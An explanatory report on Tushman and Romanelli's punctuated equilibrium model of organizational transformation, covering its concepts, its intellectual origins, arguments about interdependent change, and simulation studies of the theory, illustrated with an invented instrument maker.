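# The punctuated equilibrium model of organizational transformation

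## What does the punctuated equilibrium model say about how organizations change?

Michael Tushman and Elaine Romanelli published the punctuated equilibrium model of organizational transformation in 1985. They argued that organizations spend most of their lives making small adjustments to their existing course, and that fundamental change comes in short episodes that alter strategy, power, structure and controls together. In their account, each episode sets the course for the next long period of small adjustments.

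Two other families of theory competed with Tushman and Romanelli's punctuated equilibrium model. Adaptation theorists held that managers continually adjust an organization to its changing surroundings. Population ecologists held that established organizations hardly change, so an industry changes mainly because old firms die and new ones start up. In *Dynamics of Organizational Change*, Pala and Vennix count these two and the punctuated equilibrium model as the most prominent explanations of organizational change. They judge Tushman and Romanelli's the most detailed of the three about cause and effect, which helped them turn the theory into a computer simulation.

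### The vocabulary of the model

The central term is *strategic orientation*, which covers what an organization does and how. Tushman and Romanelli gloss it as "the business the firm is in and how it competes", and they divide it into five domains:

- core beliefs and values, meaning what members take the organization to be for and what they regard as good work;
- products, markets, technology and competitive timing (whether the firm tries to be first with a new product, for instance, or follows once others have shown that it sells);
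- the distribution of power, or whose view prevails when departments disagree;
- structure, or how the organization divides into units and who reports to whom;
- control systems, such as the budgets, measurements and rewards through which managers steer the work.

A *convergent period* is a long stretch in which an organization makes only small changes that fit its existing strategic orientation. It hires, revises its products, rewrites procedures and opens branches, and these changes usually make its activities more consistent with its chosen course. Meanwhile it builds up *inertia*, which Tushman and Romanelli define as "resistance to all but incremental change". An organization that is inert in this sense may still be busy and even inventive, so long as its inventions suit what it already does.

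A *reorientation* is a short period in which strategy, power, structure and control systems change together. Tushman and Romanelli require the changes to be both simultaneous and discontinuous, so a sharp change in only one domain does not qualify, and neither does gradual change in all of them over twenty years. A *recreation* is a reorientation that also changes the organization's core values, such as its beliefs about good work. The definitions don't specify how short the period must be, so anyone who tests the model has to choose a limit.

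They also do not provide a scale for measuring how far an organization has moved. Pala and Vennix point out that a firm's technology may be A, B or C, but no one can subtract A from B to measure the difference. A change counts as convergent if it fits the organization's existing orientation. Its cost and the attention it attracts are poor guides to whether it does.

An invented company, Harrow Instruments, illustrates the distinctions. It has 120 employees and makes laboratory balances for universities. Its people believe that accuracy matters most. Engineers make the final decisions, the firm has three departments (design, workshop and sales), and managers judge performance by measurement error and returned goods.

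| Year | What happens at Harrow | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The firm brings out a balance that reads one more decimal place. | Convergent: a better version of the same product for the same buyers |
| 6 | It borrows heavily and builds a second workshop, the largest expense in its history. | Convergent: more of the same work, at greater scale |
| 9 | The founder retires. The chief designer succeeds her and keeps her policies. | Convergent: the person at the top changes, but engineers still have the last word |
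| 12 | A new accountant adds monthly cost reports to the error statistics. | Convergent: one domain shifts a little and the others stay put |
| 15–16 | Within fourteen months the firm stops making balances for universities and starts to build automated weighing stations for food factories. Sales and software managers displace engineers on the executive committee, two customer divisions replace the three departments, and bonuses come to depend on the profit from each contract. | Reorientation: strategy, power, structure and controls change together, while staff still put accuracy first |
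| 15–16, in another version | The same changes take place, and the new leaders also abandon the old creed: a station that never stops is now worth more than one that never errs. | Recreation: core values change too |

Harrow could also reach the same result gradually. Suppose it hires two programmers a year from year 5 onward, sells its first weighing station in year 8, gives software a seat on the committee in year 11, reorganizes in year 14 and rewrites its bonus rules in year 17. By then it differs from the original firm as much as it would after the fourteen-month upheaval. Harrow has undergone a *transformation*, a fundamental change in most or all domains at any speed, but not a reorientation. Tushman and Romanelli's model implies that gradual transformations like this are rare.

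The two versions are also harder to tell apart in practice than in theory. If the upheaval of year 15 had begun with a few programmers hired in year 9, an observer would measure seven years of change from those first hires but fourteen months from the decision to leave the university market.

### Where the idea came from

Tushman saw sudden organizational change before he had a theory of it. As an engineering student he worked at General Radio, an electronics company in the Boston area, while it lost market share and came close to failure. Engineers from his car pool lost their jobs. The company then got a new chief executive, made sweeping changes and renamed itself GenRad. In *Understanding Organization Change and Innovation*, an interview by Amis (2018), Tushman traced his interest in sudden change to this episode and doubted that any theoretical frame had led him to it: "I just saw it."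 As a doctoral student he met specialists in organizational change who stressed communication and trust, which he found naive after General Radio. He also thought the literature neglected changes that ran through a whole organization at once. One company cannot show how common the pattern is, and Tushman was recalling events from decades earlier.

Other researchers were approaching the same idea through company histories. In 1980 Danny Miller and Peter Friesen described what they called momentum. A firm that has begun to centralize tends to go on centralizing, one that has begun to take risks tends to take more, and when the direction does reverse, it reverses in many respects at about the same time. Miller's *Evolution and Revolution* (1982) then gave an economic reason for delaying change. The parts of an organization's structure form a configuration, so a manager who alters one part to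 suit a new market may put it at odds with all the others. That disharmony can do more harm than the adjustment does good, in which case it is better to leave the structure alone for years and then change many parts together. Miller claimed only that this "may sometimes" be the most economical course. He was arguing about when firms benefit from sudden change, whether or not they actually change that way. Tushman and Romanelli made the bolder claim that organizations do behave this way.

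The model takes its name from palaeontology. In *Punctuated Equilibria* (1972), Eldredge and Gould argued against what they called phyletic gradualism, the view that a whole ancestral population turns slowly and evenly into a new species. If that view were right, a good fossil record would contain long series of intermediate forms. Such series are scarce, which palaeontologists since Darwin had blamed on an imperfect record. Eldredge and Gould replied that many of the breaks are real. They relied on an account of speciation that most biologists by then accepted, and which Dresow, in *Punctuated equilibria in the 1970s*, traces to Ernst Mayr. A small population becomes isolated at the edge of its parent species' range, adapts quickly to local conditions, and loses the ability to interbreed with the parent stock. Once established, the new species changes little. If it later spreads back into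 the parent's territory, it appears suddenly in the local rock, with no intermediate forms beneath it. One of their examples was the Jurassic oyster *Gryphaea*, which an earlier generation had considered a classic case of gradual change. Later work found that the genus had appeared abruptly and then shown no progressive trend.

Mayr's explanation of the stable phase resembles Miller's argument about structure, because in both the parts keep each other from changing. Mayr supposed that a species' genes are ordinarily so closely adapted to one another that natural selection cannot easily change them piece by piece.

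The resemblance to the biological model weakens at the moment of change. In Eldredge and Gould's account, a small offshoot becomes a new species elsewhere while the parent species survives largely unchanged. A sudden break in the fossils at one site records the new species' arrival. In Tushman and Romanelli's account, a single organization remakes itself and its earlier form disappears. A closer counterpart to the biological story would be a start-up that works out a new way of doing business at the margin of a market, then moves into territory that an unchanged older firm still occupies. Population ecologists, who are Tushman and Romanelli's rivals, describe roughly this process. Executives also choose a reorientation with some aim in mind, even if they choose badly, whereas Eldredge and Gould treated isolated populations' ventures into new environments as random with respect to any long-term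 trend.

"Rapid" is also a relative term. Eldredge and Gould meant rapid compared with the whole duration of a species, and Dresow complains that popular writers keep mistaking their punctuations for explosive bursts of evolution like the one usually associated with the Cambrian period. An organizational upheaval is likewise short only compared with the years of convergence around it. Fossils provide no evidence about whether companies change in bursts, so the organizational theory takes only its name and general pattern from biology.

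The palaeontologists warned that expectations affect what an observer sees, and they admitted that their own view was as much a preconception as the one they attacked. This warning does apply to company histories. A historian who divides a firm's past into eras will find a break wherever one era ends, and a manager who looks back on a slow change may remember it as a single decision.

Eldredge and Gould drew on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn for part of this argument, and his *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) resembles the organizational model more closely than the fossil record does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he held that in normal periods scientists work within a paradigm, which supplies both puzzles and the tools to solve them. A crisis arises when they lose confidence that the paradigm can deal with especially worrying puzzles,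 called anomalies. A revolution may then replace the paradigm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn (1922—1996)* says such shifts "punctuated periods of stasis or normal science". The same scientific field replaces one framework with another, much as a firm does in a reorientation, and trouble accumulates before the break. Kuhn later moved towards an evolutionary view of science.

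In 1991 the management scholar Connie Gersick compared six theories from six fields: Daniel Levinson's on adult lives, her own on project groups, Tushman and Romanelli's on organizations, Kuhn's on science, the palaeontologists' on species, and Ilya Prigogine and Isabelle Stengers's on physical systems. In each she found long periods of stability, when what she called a system's *deep structure* persists, and brief periods of upheaval, when it breaks down. Deep structure is the set of interdependent basic choices about what parts a system consists of and what activities keep it going. Early choices exclude some later options and favour compatible ones, so the set is hard to change one piece at a time. For an organization, deep structure corresponds closely to strategic orientation.

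Her comparison showed that the six theories have a common form, and it gave researchers in different fields a shared vocabulary. It is weaker as evidence, because the theories did not arise independently (the palaeontologists had read Kuhn, and Tushman and Romanelli took up the palaeontologists' term) and because she chose them for the pattern they share. A search for gradualist theories in the same fields would have found many.

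### What Tushman and Romanelli reject

The model conflicts with the common belief that small changes add up to large ones. According to Gersick, gradualists assume that a system can accept almost any change at any time if it is small enough. She argues that deep structure limits which small changes can take hold. Under the model, twenty successive improvements to Harrow's balances make the firm very good at balances but bring it no nearer to weighing stations. They may even take it further away, because each one strengthens the engineers and methods that suit balances.

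Tushman and Romanelli also disagreed with theorists who saw a fixed sequence of stages in organizational life. Larry Greiner, for example, had argued in 1972 that growing companies pass through five phases in a set order, with a management crisis between each phase and the next. Both models include upheavals, but in the 1985 model they follow no set order. The number, timing and direction of reorientations vary from one organization to another, so of two firms that start out alike, one may have gone through four after thirty years and the other none.

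The model falls between the two older families of theory, population ecology and adaptation theory, on how adaptable organizations are. During convergent periods, an organization resists fundamental change, much as population ecologists would expect. During a reorientation, it changes as deeply as adaptation theorists would expect, but in a single episode.

Meyer, Brooks and Goes (1990), in *Environmental Jolts and Industry Revolutions*, classified theories of change by whether the change is continuous or discontinuous and whether it happens mainly to single organizations or to whole industries. They call continuous change in a single organization adaptation and discontinuous change metamorphosis; the corresponding terms for an industry are evolution and revolution. Tushman and Romanelli's model is a theory of metamorphosis. On this scheme, many of the contradictions in the literature come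 from comparing theories about different things, since an industry can evolve steadily while individual firms in it change abruptly. However, adaptation and metamorphosis both describe single organizations, so the scheme does not resolve the dispute between theories of the two.

### Three claims that evidence could contradict

The model combines several claims that could be true or false independently. Researchers later tested the following three against the histories of American minicomputer makers.

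**Fundamental change comes in bursts.** A researcher can test this by recording when each domain changed in many organizations and checking whether the dates cluster. Enough organizations that transformed over many years, as Harrow did in the slow version of its story, would count against the claim.

**Small steps do not accumulate into a transformation.** Testing this claim requires evidence about small changes, which studies of dramatic episodes tend to leave out. A researcher would ask whether organizations that made many minor changes were transformed more often than those that made few. The claim can be false even where change does come in bursts. If years of quiet hiring made Harrow's sudden move into weighing stations possible, for example, then small steps contributed to the burst.

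**Particular events set off the bursts of change.** Tushman and Romanelli named poor performance, major change in the environment and the arrival of new leaders. In their view, the environment acts indirectly. As Pala and Vennix stress, outside conditions may give a firm reason to reorient, but someone inside has to perceive that the firm no longer suits those conditions. A fair test of these triggers has to include organizations that faced such an event and did not transform, which histories of famous turnarounds omit. Bursts could also occur without such an event. Gersick's project groups changed their approach at about the midpoint of their allotted time, whether that was days or months.

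## Why would an organization hold one course for years and then change everything at once?

In Tushman and Romanelli's explanation, a firm that does well under its present strategic orientation has good reason to get better at it, but the steps it takes to improve also make the firm harder to change. This becomes a problem only when its environment changes, which may be many years later.

### From success to breakdown

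Suppose Harrow Instruments, a fictional maker of laboratory balances, sells everything it can build in its early years. Its managers repeat what worked. They write down the calibration procedure, hire engineers who know precision mechanics, buy machines that cut one kind of beam, and promise universities spare parts for fifteen years. These routines and commitments make the firm better at its work. A new engineer learns in a month what took the founder three years, and the workshop can start building from a drawing without asking the designer to explain it.

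They also raise inertia. The machines cut only that beam, and the engineers owe their authority to a skill that matters for balances. As departments come to rely on each other's habits, a change in one disturbs more of the rest. In *Organizational Change and Development*, a review of research on change, Weick and Quinn (1999) cite Danny Miller's later finding that successful firms discard people and practices that seem peripheral to their success, pay less attention to signs that they should change, and drift towards extremes of either risk-taking or caution. Harrow, for example, might dismiss its only programmer.

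Then food factories start to buy automated weighing equipment while university budgets shrink. Harrow's fit declines, although nothing inside the firm has got worse. Managers respond with what they know and make better, cheaper balances. This may hold up sales for a while, but it makes the firm more dependent on balances. Profits fall, the bank asks questions and good people leave. Eventually enough powerful people conclude that the old course is finished, and the firm abandons several basic choices within a short time. In *A Model of Organizational Change*, Frechette and Spital (1991) describe the irony that the pressure for stability created by success ultimately produces the need for change.

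None of this requires a sudden shock. Harrow could go through an upheaval even if university budgets shrank by two per cent a year, as long as something kept it from adjusting gradually.

### Gersick's three barriers

Gersick attributed the failure to correct course to cognition, motivation and obligation.

Cognition is a barrier because people interpret events through the deep structure they already have. When university orders fall, Harrow's managers ask which competitor has built a better balance. They do not consider that balances may be the wrong product, and they see a report on food factories as irrelevant to their business.

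Motivation is a barrier even for people who see the problem. A change of course threatens their standing, discards years of their work and begins a period in which nobody knows what will work. Harrow's chief designer may understand the market for weighing stations but also know that he would no longer be in charge of anything important after the change.

Obligations to others can prevent change even when people inside an organization are willing to make it. Harrow has promised spare parts, borrowed against its workshop and signed contracts with suppliers. Romanelli and Tushman (1994) likewise argued that competitive, regulatory and technological systems outside an organization reinforce its managers' choices.

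The history of the vacuum-tube industry suggests that ignorance of a new technology is often not the main obstacle to change. RCA and Sylvania were among the leading tube makers in the mid-1950s. Many such firms entered the transistor business, and RCA did well at first, but both it and Sylvania eventually left. These firms understood the transistor but may still have misjudged how to make money from it, so a cognitive barrier remains possible, though motivation and obligation were probably more important.

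Each barrier calls for a different remedy. Someone from outside the firm may see what insiders overlook, and a crisis may make staying the course more frightening than changing, but neither frees the firm from commitments such as a loan agreement.

The barriers are also useful most of the time. A firm that reconsidered its purpose after every bad quarter would struggle to become good at anything, and buyers of scientific instruments want a supplier that will still make them in ten years. The population ecologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1984 that competition favours organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. Reliability depends on reproducing the same structure, so inert organizations tend to survive. Managers also can't easily tell a temporary dip from a lasting decline while it is happening, and Harrow's persistence looks foolish only in hindsight,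 because university orders never recovered.

These arguments explain why Harrow delays, but not why it would then change its products, distribution of power and bonuses together rather than overcome its barriers in one domain at a time.

### Why partial change fails

Organizations change everything at once because, as Miller argued, their parts depend on each other. Suppose Harrow has two choices to make, what it sells and how it runs itself, and each has an old and a new version. The figures are invented and represent annual profit.

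| | Engineers decide, and bonuses reward accuracy | Sales and software managers decide, and bonuses reward contract profit |
|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory balances** | 10 | 6 |
| **Automated weighing stations** | 6 | 14 |

If Harrow sells weighing stations under its old management, engineers delay each contract to perfect the sensor, and nobody earns a bonus for finishing on time. If it keeps selling balances but installs the new management, cost-cutting spoils the accuracy that universities pay for. Either change alone cuts profit from 10 to 6, while making both raises it to 14. The value of new products thus depends on the management, because switching to them loses 4 under the old management and gains 8 under the new.

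If the head of products and the head of personnel decide separately, each will correctly conclude that changing one department would not be worthwhile while the other stayed as it was. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Matrix of Change*, the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed mathematically that interactions of this kind can make it impossible to put a complex new system in place through fully decentralized decisions, so someone has to coordinate the parts.

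Weick and Quinn give an example from the literature on authority. Top managers who want a less authoritarian firm order their subordinates to make more decisions, but still judge those decisions by whether they would have made them. The subordinates try to guess what the managers want and sometimes guess wrong. The managers then repeat the order more forcefully, and performance gets worse.

By the table's figures, gradual change can still be better than no change. Over three years, Harrow would earn 30 by staying as it is and 42 by changing both choices at once. If it changed one choice immediately and the other a year later, it would earn 6, 14 and 14, or 34 in all. If the second change came two years after the first, it would earn only 26. A patient owner who trusted the plan could therefore get through a short halfway stage, but partial change fails when managers judge each step by its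 immediate result or when that stage lasts too long.

A similar calculation shows why managers might wait even if they see the situation clearly and aren't afraid to change. Suppose that the new combination at first earns only 8 a year and that its profit grows by 1 each year as food factories buy more equipment. It overtakes the old combination after two years. But if the change has a one-time cost of 12 and the board expects three years of benefit at the current gap, the move doesn't break even until the gap reaches 4, in the sixth year. Harrow would then hold its course for six years and change everything in the next.

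### Short upheavals and busy stable periods

Managers also have a reason to hurry through the halfway stage, since each year in it leaves Harrow 4 worse off than under the old arrangement and 8 worse off than under the new one. Tushman, William Newman and Romanelli gave three more reasons in *Convergence and Upheaval* (1986). The new elements support each other once they are all in place, slow change gives opponents time to organize, and a long transition prolongs the uncertainty that distracts staff and customers. Once Harrow reaches the new combination, any single step away from it would leave the company 8 worse off, twice the loss from a single step away from the old one, and the next convergent period can begin immediately.

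This reasoning explains why managers would want a short upheaval, but it is less clear whether they can manage one. Weick and Quinn, drawing on work by Henry Mintzberg and Frances Westley, describe episodic change as slower than other change because of its wide scope, and as seldom fully carried out. They also point to research on people who try to stop smoking, most of whom relapse three or four times before the change lasts. Individual smokers are weak evidence about firms, but Michael Beer and colleagues found several false starts in one company's efforts to renew itself. If a reorientation took, say, three attempts over eight years, it would be hard to recognize as a burst.

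People can also make the opposite mistake and take activity for upheaval. Gersick compared deep structure to the playing field and rules of a game, and a stable period to the game in play. The score changes, players come and go, and a team may throw out its tactics at half-time, but the rules stay the same. Weick and Quinn cite Paul Bate's study of British Rail, which changed from a production-led bureaucracy to a market-led one. This must have felt like a great change to its staff, but the railway remained a top-down bureaucracy. A later move towards a network of partners with distributed power did alter the underlying scheme. *The Rhythm of Change*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, argues that observers overrate turbulence because they notice the things that change and overlook the far larger number that do not.

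### How strongly must the domains depend on each other?

The argument requires that the two choices be interdependent and that changing only one of them lower profit. Let *o* be the profit with both choices old, *n* the profit with both new, and *m* the profit with one of each. Economists call two choices complements when making one raises the gain from making the other, so here *n* − *m* must be greater than *m* − *o*. The second condition is that *m* is less than *o*. If *m* were 11 instead of 6, Harrow's choices would still be complements, because the first change would gain 1 and the second 3. But each change would raise profit immediately, so the firm could change gradually without any drop in profit.

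The requirement is stricter with five domains. If each domain has one old and one new version, a firm could change them one by one in 120 different orders, and gradual change is blocked only if every order includes a step that leaves the firm worse off. A single safe order, perhaps with controls first and products last, would make gradual change possible. Managers might not know which order is safe, and trying them out is expensive. That is a weaker obstacle than the one Tushman and Romanelli describe, because it concerns what managers know and not what the organization can do.

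When an organization's domains are loosely coupled, one can change without much effect on the others, so they do not need to change at the same time. A university department can rewrite its syllabus without waiting for the payroll office to install new software. Changes in such an organization should be scattered over time. They also may not produce any larger change, since an improvement in one domain does not spread to the others. Weick and Quinn call the results pockets of innovation, which may prove useful in some future environment.

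Theorists of continuous change hold that small adjustments across many units can accumulate into a substantial change. As Weick and Quinn read them, these theorists also assume tight interdependence. When one of Harrow's departments starts to do something new, its neighbours may therefore push it back into line, or they may adjust to it and pass the change along. Tushman and Romanelli assume that the neighbours will push back, but interdependence alone does not determine which will happen.

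*Change and complementarities in the new competitive landscape*, a survey of European firms from 1992 to 1996, found widespread but not revolutionary change in structures, processes and boundaries. Its analysis suggests that such innovations tend to cluster, which fits the idea that choices depend on each other, but the clustering did not come with general upheaval. Even a clear record of bursts of change would not prove that interdependence was the cause, since *An Organizational Learning Model of Convergence and Reorientation* attributes the same pattern to the way organizations learn from experience.

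### Why some organizations change faster than others

The payoff argument treats an organization as if it had one set of interests, and it does little to explain why two similar firms would change at different speeds. Royston Greenwood and C. R. Hinings address that problem in *Understanding Radical Organizational Change* (1996), where they separate the scope of change from its pace. Radical change, which this report calls transformation, moves an organization from one template to another. A template is a structure together with the ideas and values that make it seem right. Radical change may be revolutionary, quickly affecting nearly everything at once, or evolutionary, unfolding slowly and gradually.

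The pace of change depends partly on a firm's field, meaning the similar organizations, regulators and professional bodies around it. In a tightly coupled field, these groups agree on what a proper organization looks like and can enforce it. Greenwood and Hinings expect radical change to be rare there and revolutionary when it comes. In looser fields, several templates are acceptable, so organizations can move between them more often and more slowly. Fields also differ in how easily ideas from elsewhere enter them. Coupling here refers to relations among organizations, not to the choices inside one firm that the payoff table covers.

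Differences within a field come from inside the organizations. Greenwood and Hinings start with groups that are dissatisfied with their share of money, status or influence. Dissatisfaction alone does not produce radical change, because an unhappy group may simply demand a larger share under the existing template. Much depends on which template the groups believe in:

- Under a status quo commitment, all groups support the present template.
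- Under an indifferent commitment, none of them cares strongly either way.
- Under a competitive commitment, some groups defend the present template while others prefer an alternative.
- Under a reformative commitment, all groups prefer an alternative.

Greenwood and Hinings expect radical change only where everyone in the organization wants it or where its groups are divided over it. They expect it to be quick in the first case and slow in the second, since defenders of the old template can resist each step. In both cases, the people who want the change need enough power, and the organization needs what they call capacity for action, meaning that its leaders understand the new template, know how to move to it and can mobilize people to do so.

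To change Harrow, the sales staff would have to do more than complain about pay. They would have to believe that a firm run for its customers is better than one run for its engineers, gain seats on the executive committee, and find someone who knows how to run a customer-focused firm. If the engineers resisted, the change could take a decade even with the payoffs in the table, because the people who would gain from the payoff of 14 may not be the ones making the decision.

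Greenwood and Hinings offered these as hypotheses, without data to test them. The hypotheses are easy to apply in hindsight, because nearly everyone will say after a quick transformation that they had wanted it. A fair test would require a record of what each group believed before the change began.

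## Does the theory produce this pattern when it is simulated?

The causes in Tushman and Romanelli's explanation act on one another. Success builds inertia, inertia delays change, delay hurts performance, poor performance creates pressure for change, and change destroys some of the inertia. Each link is plausible by itself, but it is much harder to tell whether together they produce long periods of calm broken by short upheavals or something else, such as steady drift or a string of failed upheavals. Repenning (1999), in *A Simulation-Based Approach to Understanding the Dynamics of Innovation Implementation*, points out that checking such a theory by intuition means trying to solve a system of differential equations mentally, and that experiments have found people very bad at this even when the system is small.

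In a simulation, the modeller writes each link in the theory as an equation and picks starting values. The computer calculates every quantity for the first week or quarter, then uses the results to calculate the next. This tests whether the assumptions are enough to produce the pattern, but it can't test whether they hold for any actual company. In *Resetting the Clock*, Larsen and Lomi (1999) simulated Hannan and Freeman's theory of inertia and described the result as a model of a theory, not of a specific or even a representative organization.

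Larsen and Lomi's work also shows that simulation can expose a gap that is easy to miss in a theory written in prose. In Hannan and Freeman's theory, inertia makes attempts at change rarer, fewer attempts make the organization more reliable, and reliability adds to inertia. Written as equations, this loop makes inertia grow without limit. Larsen and Lomi found it hard to get an explicit answer from the literature about what stops the growth, so they added the assumption that long periods without change build up pressure until the organization makes some attempts anyway.

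### A first model with thirty quiet years

Frechette and Spital simulated Tushman and Romanelli's theory in 1991. The simulated company becomes ready for change when its performance falls short of its goals or when it remembers that earlier changes worked. It tries incremental changes first. These help for three or four years, then begin to do harm because the company has used up the gains available from its existing course. Strategic changes take longer, need a bigger shortfall to trigger them, and usually succeed.

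When Frechette and Spital gave the shortfall a sudden push, their model produced quiet periods of about 30 years separated by bursts of 7 to 10 years. This matches the theory in outline, but the durations follow from the values they chose, and they had not yet compared the output with any company's records. They had also assumed that strategic change needs a larger shortfall than incremental change does, which largely guarantees long quiet periods. The bursts were not very short either. They were closer in length to the gradual version of Harrow Instruments' story, which took 12 years, than to the version in which the firm remade itself in 14 months.

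Frechette and Spital also varied the simulated company's habits. A company that looked only at its shortfall ("If it ain't broke, don't fix it") kept making incremental changes long after they had stopped working, and its shortfall grew very large before it tried anything bigger. A company that also learned from its failures stopped sooner and did much better overall. But a company that relied almost entirely on that experience ("If it works, do it again") did worse than the balanced one. It dropped failing changes so quickly that its shortfall never grew large enough to provoke the big burst of change that would have improved its performance later. Frechette and Spital hypothesized that firms may reach outstanding long-run performance more readily through cycles than through smooth progress. This result depends on their assumption that only a large shortfall makes people ready for strategic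 change. If managers could see a declining fit early and act on it, the smooth path would not have this disadvantage.

### Organizations that cannot stop reorienting

In *Problems and Paradoxes in a Model of Punctuated Organizational Change*, Sastry (1997) checked whether the causal links in the 1985 theory were complete and consistent. Under a wide range of conditions, her simulated organizations failed after they reoriented.

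Performance in her model depends on *appropriateness* and *competence*. Appropriateness is how closely the organization's strategic orientation matches the one its environment requires, and competence is how efficiently the organization does its work. Competence rises with inertia, since the routines that make an organization hard to change also make it efficient. When performance falls short, pressure to change builds, and the organization reorients if it still can. Reorientation improves appropriateness but lowers inertia, and with it competence.

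Invented figures for Harrow show why this is dangerous. Performance is the product of the two quantities, each of which runs from 0 to 1.

| Moment | Appropriateness | Competence | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| University orders are healthy | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Universities cut their budgets | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Harrow has just moved into weighing stations | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Harrow has reorganized again | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |

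The move into weighing stations was right, but performance is lower just after it than just before. A board that looks only at performance will conclude that the move failed and order another. The second reorientation takes Harrow away from a course that suited its market and destroys half of its remaining competence. Performance falls and pressure rises again. The firm also has less inertia, so it is even easier to change. Pala and Vennix report that Sastry's simulated organizations kept reorienting past the best point until they collapsed.

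Sastry proposed two repairs. The first is a routine for monitoring fit, in which decision makers consider whether the organization still suits its environment as well as how much pressure they face. Their judgment of fit affects both whether they change course and how far. In the third row of the table, Harrow's managers would see that their new course was appropriate and keep it despite the poor results.

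The second fix is the *trial period*, a rule that leaders make no further change for a set time after a reorientation. Without it, simulated organizations started new changes so soon after the last one that they never rebuilt their competence. Sastry found that outside events could set the pace of change in some environments, but in turbulent ones an organization survived only if it set its own pace and temporarily stopped evaluating its performance.

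Monitoring fit does not solve this problem because in a turbulent environment the firm keeps finding a real misfit. Suppose that each reorientation halves Harrow's competence, that the firm regains 0.1 of competence a year up to a maximum of 1, and that appropriateness is 1 in the first year after a reorientation and drops by 0.1 in each later year. If Harrow reorients every year, its strategy is always right, but its competence and performance both settle at 0.2. If it reorients every five years, its strategy is out of date most of the time, but its performance over the cycle is 0.60, 0.63, 0.64, 0.63 and 0.60, which averages 0.62. If it reorients every ten years, the average falls to 0.46. The best interval depends on how fast the firm relearns and how fast its market moves, and an actual board would know neither.

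If leaders choose a bad course and ignore the results during a two-year trial period, they will discover the mistake two years late. In the simulation, however, a reorientation moves the organization towards the course that the environment requires. Pala and Vennix remark that Sastry seems to assume that every attempt at change succeeds, and that Tushman and Romanelli also say little about failed attempts. The trial period keeps leaders from abandoning good changes too early, so it looks better in a model where few changes are bad.

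In *The Role of Proactive Strategic Planning in Punctuated Organizational Change*, Schurer and Hovmand rebuilt Sastry's model to remove another restriction. Her organizations react only to poor results, whereas most firms also make plans. Their simulated managers forecast what the environment will require some quarters ahead and act on the expected mismatch. Over 40 quarters, organizations that planned changed sooner and more often, and performed better on average. But the planning routine did very poorly in erratic or frequently changing environments. One likely reason is that forecasts based on past trends are often wrong there, so managers give up competence to prepare for conditions that never arrive. Schurer and Hovmand warn that their planning routine is very abstract and may lack important features of real planning.

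### Was the fault in the theory or in the model?

Researchers have drawn opposite lessons from Sastry's result. Repenning cites it as a case in which the assumptions of a widely cited theory were not enough to generate the behaviour it was meant to explain. Schurer and Hovmand say her simulation supported the theory's causal account and added useful advice for executives.

Pala and Vennix take a third position, that Sastry left out part of the theory. They argue that the 1985 theory already included the first repair, since Tushman and Romanelli made managers' perception of a misfit a condition for reorientation. On their view, a simulation in which managers ignore fit misrepresents the theory, so its collapse doesn't reveal a gap in the theory.

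They also object to the link from inertia to competence. They read Tushman and Romanelli as saying that both grow out of the same process, as people settle into working relationships, norms and commitments, and that inertia does not cause competence. In Sastry's model, a young firm with a perfect strategy has little inertia, so it has little competence, performs badly and reorients unnecessarily. If competence does not come from inertia, low inertia need not push a firm into change.

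Pala and Vennix are probably right that the original theory includes monitoring fit. Sastry's experiment still shows which part of the theory the rest depends on. Many summaries of the model say only that poor performance triggers reorientation, and Sastry's simulations show that an organization that followed only this rule would destroy itself. Pala and Vennix also describe the trial period, but they don't claim that Tushman and Romanelli had already thought of it, and the definition of a reorientation doesn't include a pause in change afterwards.

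### Pressure against a threshold

Pala and Vennix then built their own model. Because they think a strategic orientation can't sensibly be expressed as a number, they measure only its fit, *F*. Fit rises through completed strategic changes and falls when the environment shifts:

*F*(*t*) = *F*(0) + ∫₀ᵗ (*g* − *l*) d*s*, or equivalently d*F*/d*t* = *g* − *l*

Here *g* is the rate at which completed changes improve fit, and *l* is the rate at which outside events reduce it. The value of *g* depends on how much the organization has changed and whether its new strategy is good, so it can be negative.

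Performance depends on fit and on *internal consistency*, or how well the organization's activities work together. Consistency grows while the organization builds routines and drops during a strategic change by an amount that depends on the size of the change. It functions much like competence in Sastry's model, except that inertia does not produce it.

Felt pressure to change, *P*, accumulates when managers perceive a poor fit or when performance stays below its target. Against it stands a threshold, *θ*, which rises with inertia, *I*. New changes start when

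*P* > *θ*(*I*)

Inertia grows with every week without strategic change and falls when a change occurs. It raises the threshold for change and slows managers' perception of fit, so an inert organization notices trouble later and needs more of it before it acts. The higher the pressure when the organization decides, the worse its new strategy is likely to be. Here Pala and Vennix draw on research by Barry Staw and colleagues, who found that people under threat consult fewer sources and think less critically about new information.

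The simulations compared a "young" organization, which starts with low inertia and low internal consistency, with an "old" one, which starts with high levels of both. An organization that has just reoriented also counts as young, whatever its age in years. In the main runs, the old organization's initial inertia was 0.5.

| What happens to the environment | Young organization | Old organization |
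|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Keeps its course and performs better and better | Keeps its course |
| Fit falls by 50% in week 5 | Starts to change in week 6 and recovers | Never changes in the first version of the model; starts in week 42 in the revised version |
| The same fall, with initial inertia of 0.8 | (not part of this run) | Changes very late, chooses an unsuitable strategy and fails |
| Fit falls by 50 points every 50 weeks | Fails | Fails sooner |
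| Such a fall every two years | (not part of this run) | Recovers before the next one |

The young organization in the first row starts with felt pressure above its threshold, because its internal consistency is low and its results are poor. Pala and Vennix explain that it does not reorient because it already fits its environment. Like Sastry's first repair, their model prevents needless reorientation when an organization fits its environment, even if pressure is high, and the pattern depends on this check.

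The old organization's failure to change in the second row surprised Pala and Vennix. Its fit halved and stayed there indefinitely because the pressure never reached the threshold. They called this behaviour invalid, since Tushman and Romanelli had written about *sustained* low performance and the model counted only the size of the performance gap, not how long it lasted. When Pala and Vennix added an extra source of pressure for a gap that persists, the old organization began to change 37 weeks after the shock.

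The addition follows the text of the theory, but the modellers made it to remove a contradiction between an earlier run and the theory. This is a sensible way to find out what the theory needs, though it means that the final model's agreement with the theory is no evidence for it. The discarded run may also describe real organizations that perform badly for years without changing course. The first version of the model shows how this could happen when inertia is so high that mediocre results never cause enough alarm.

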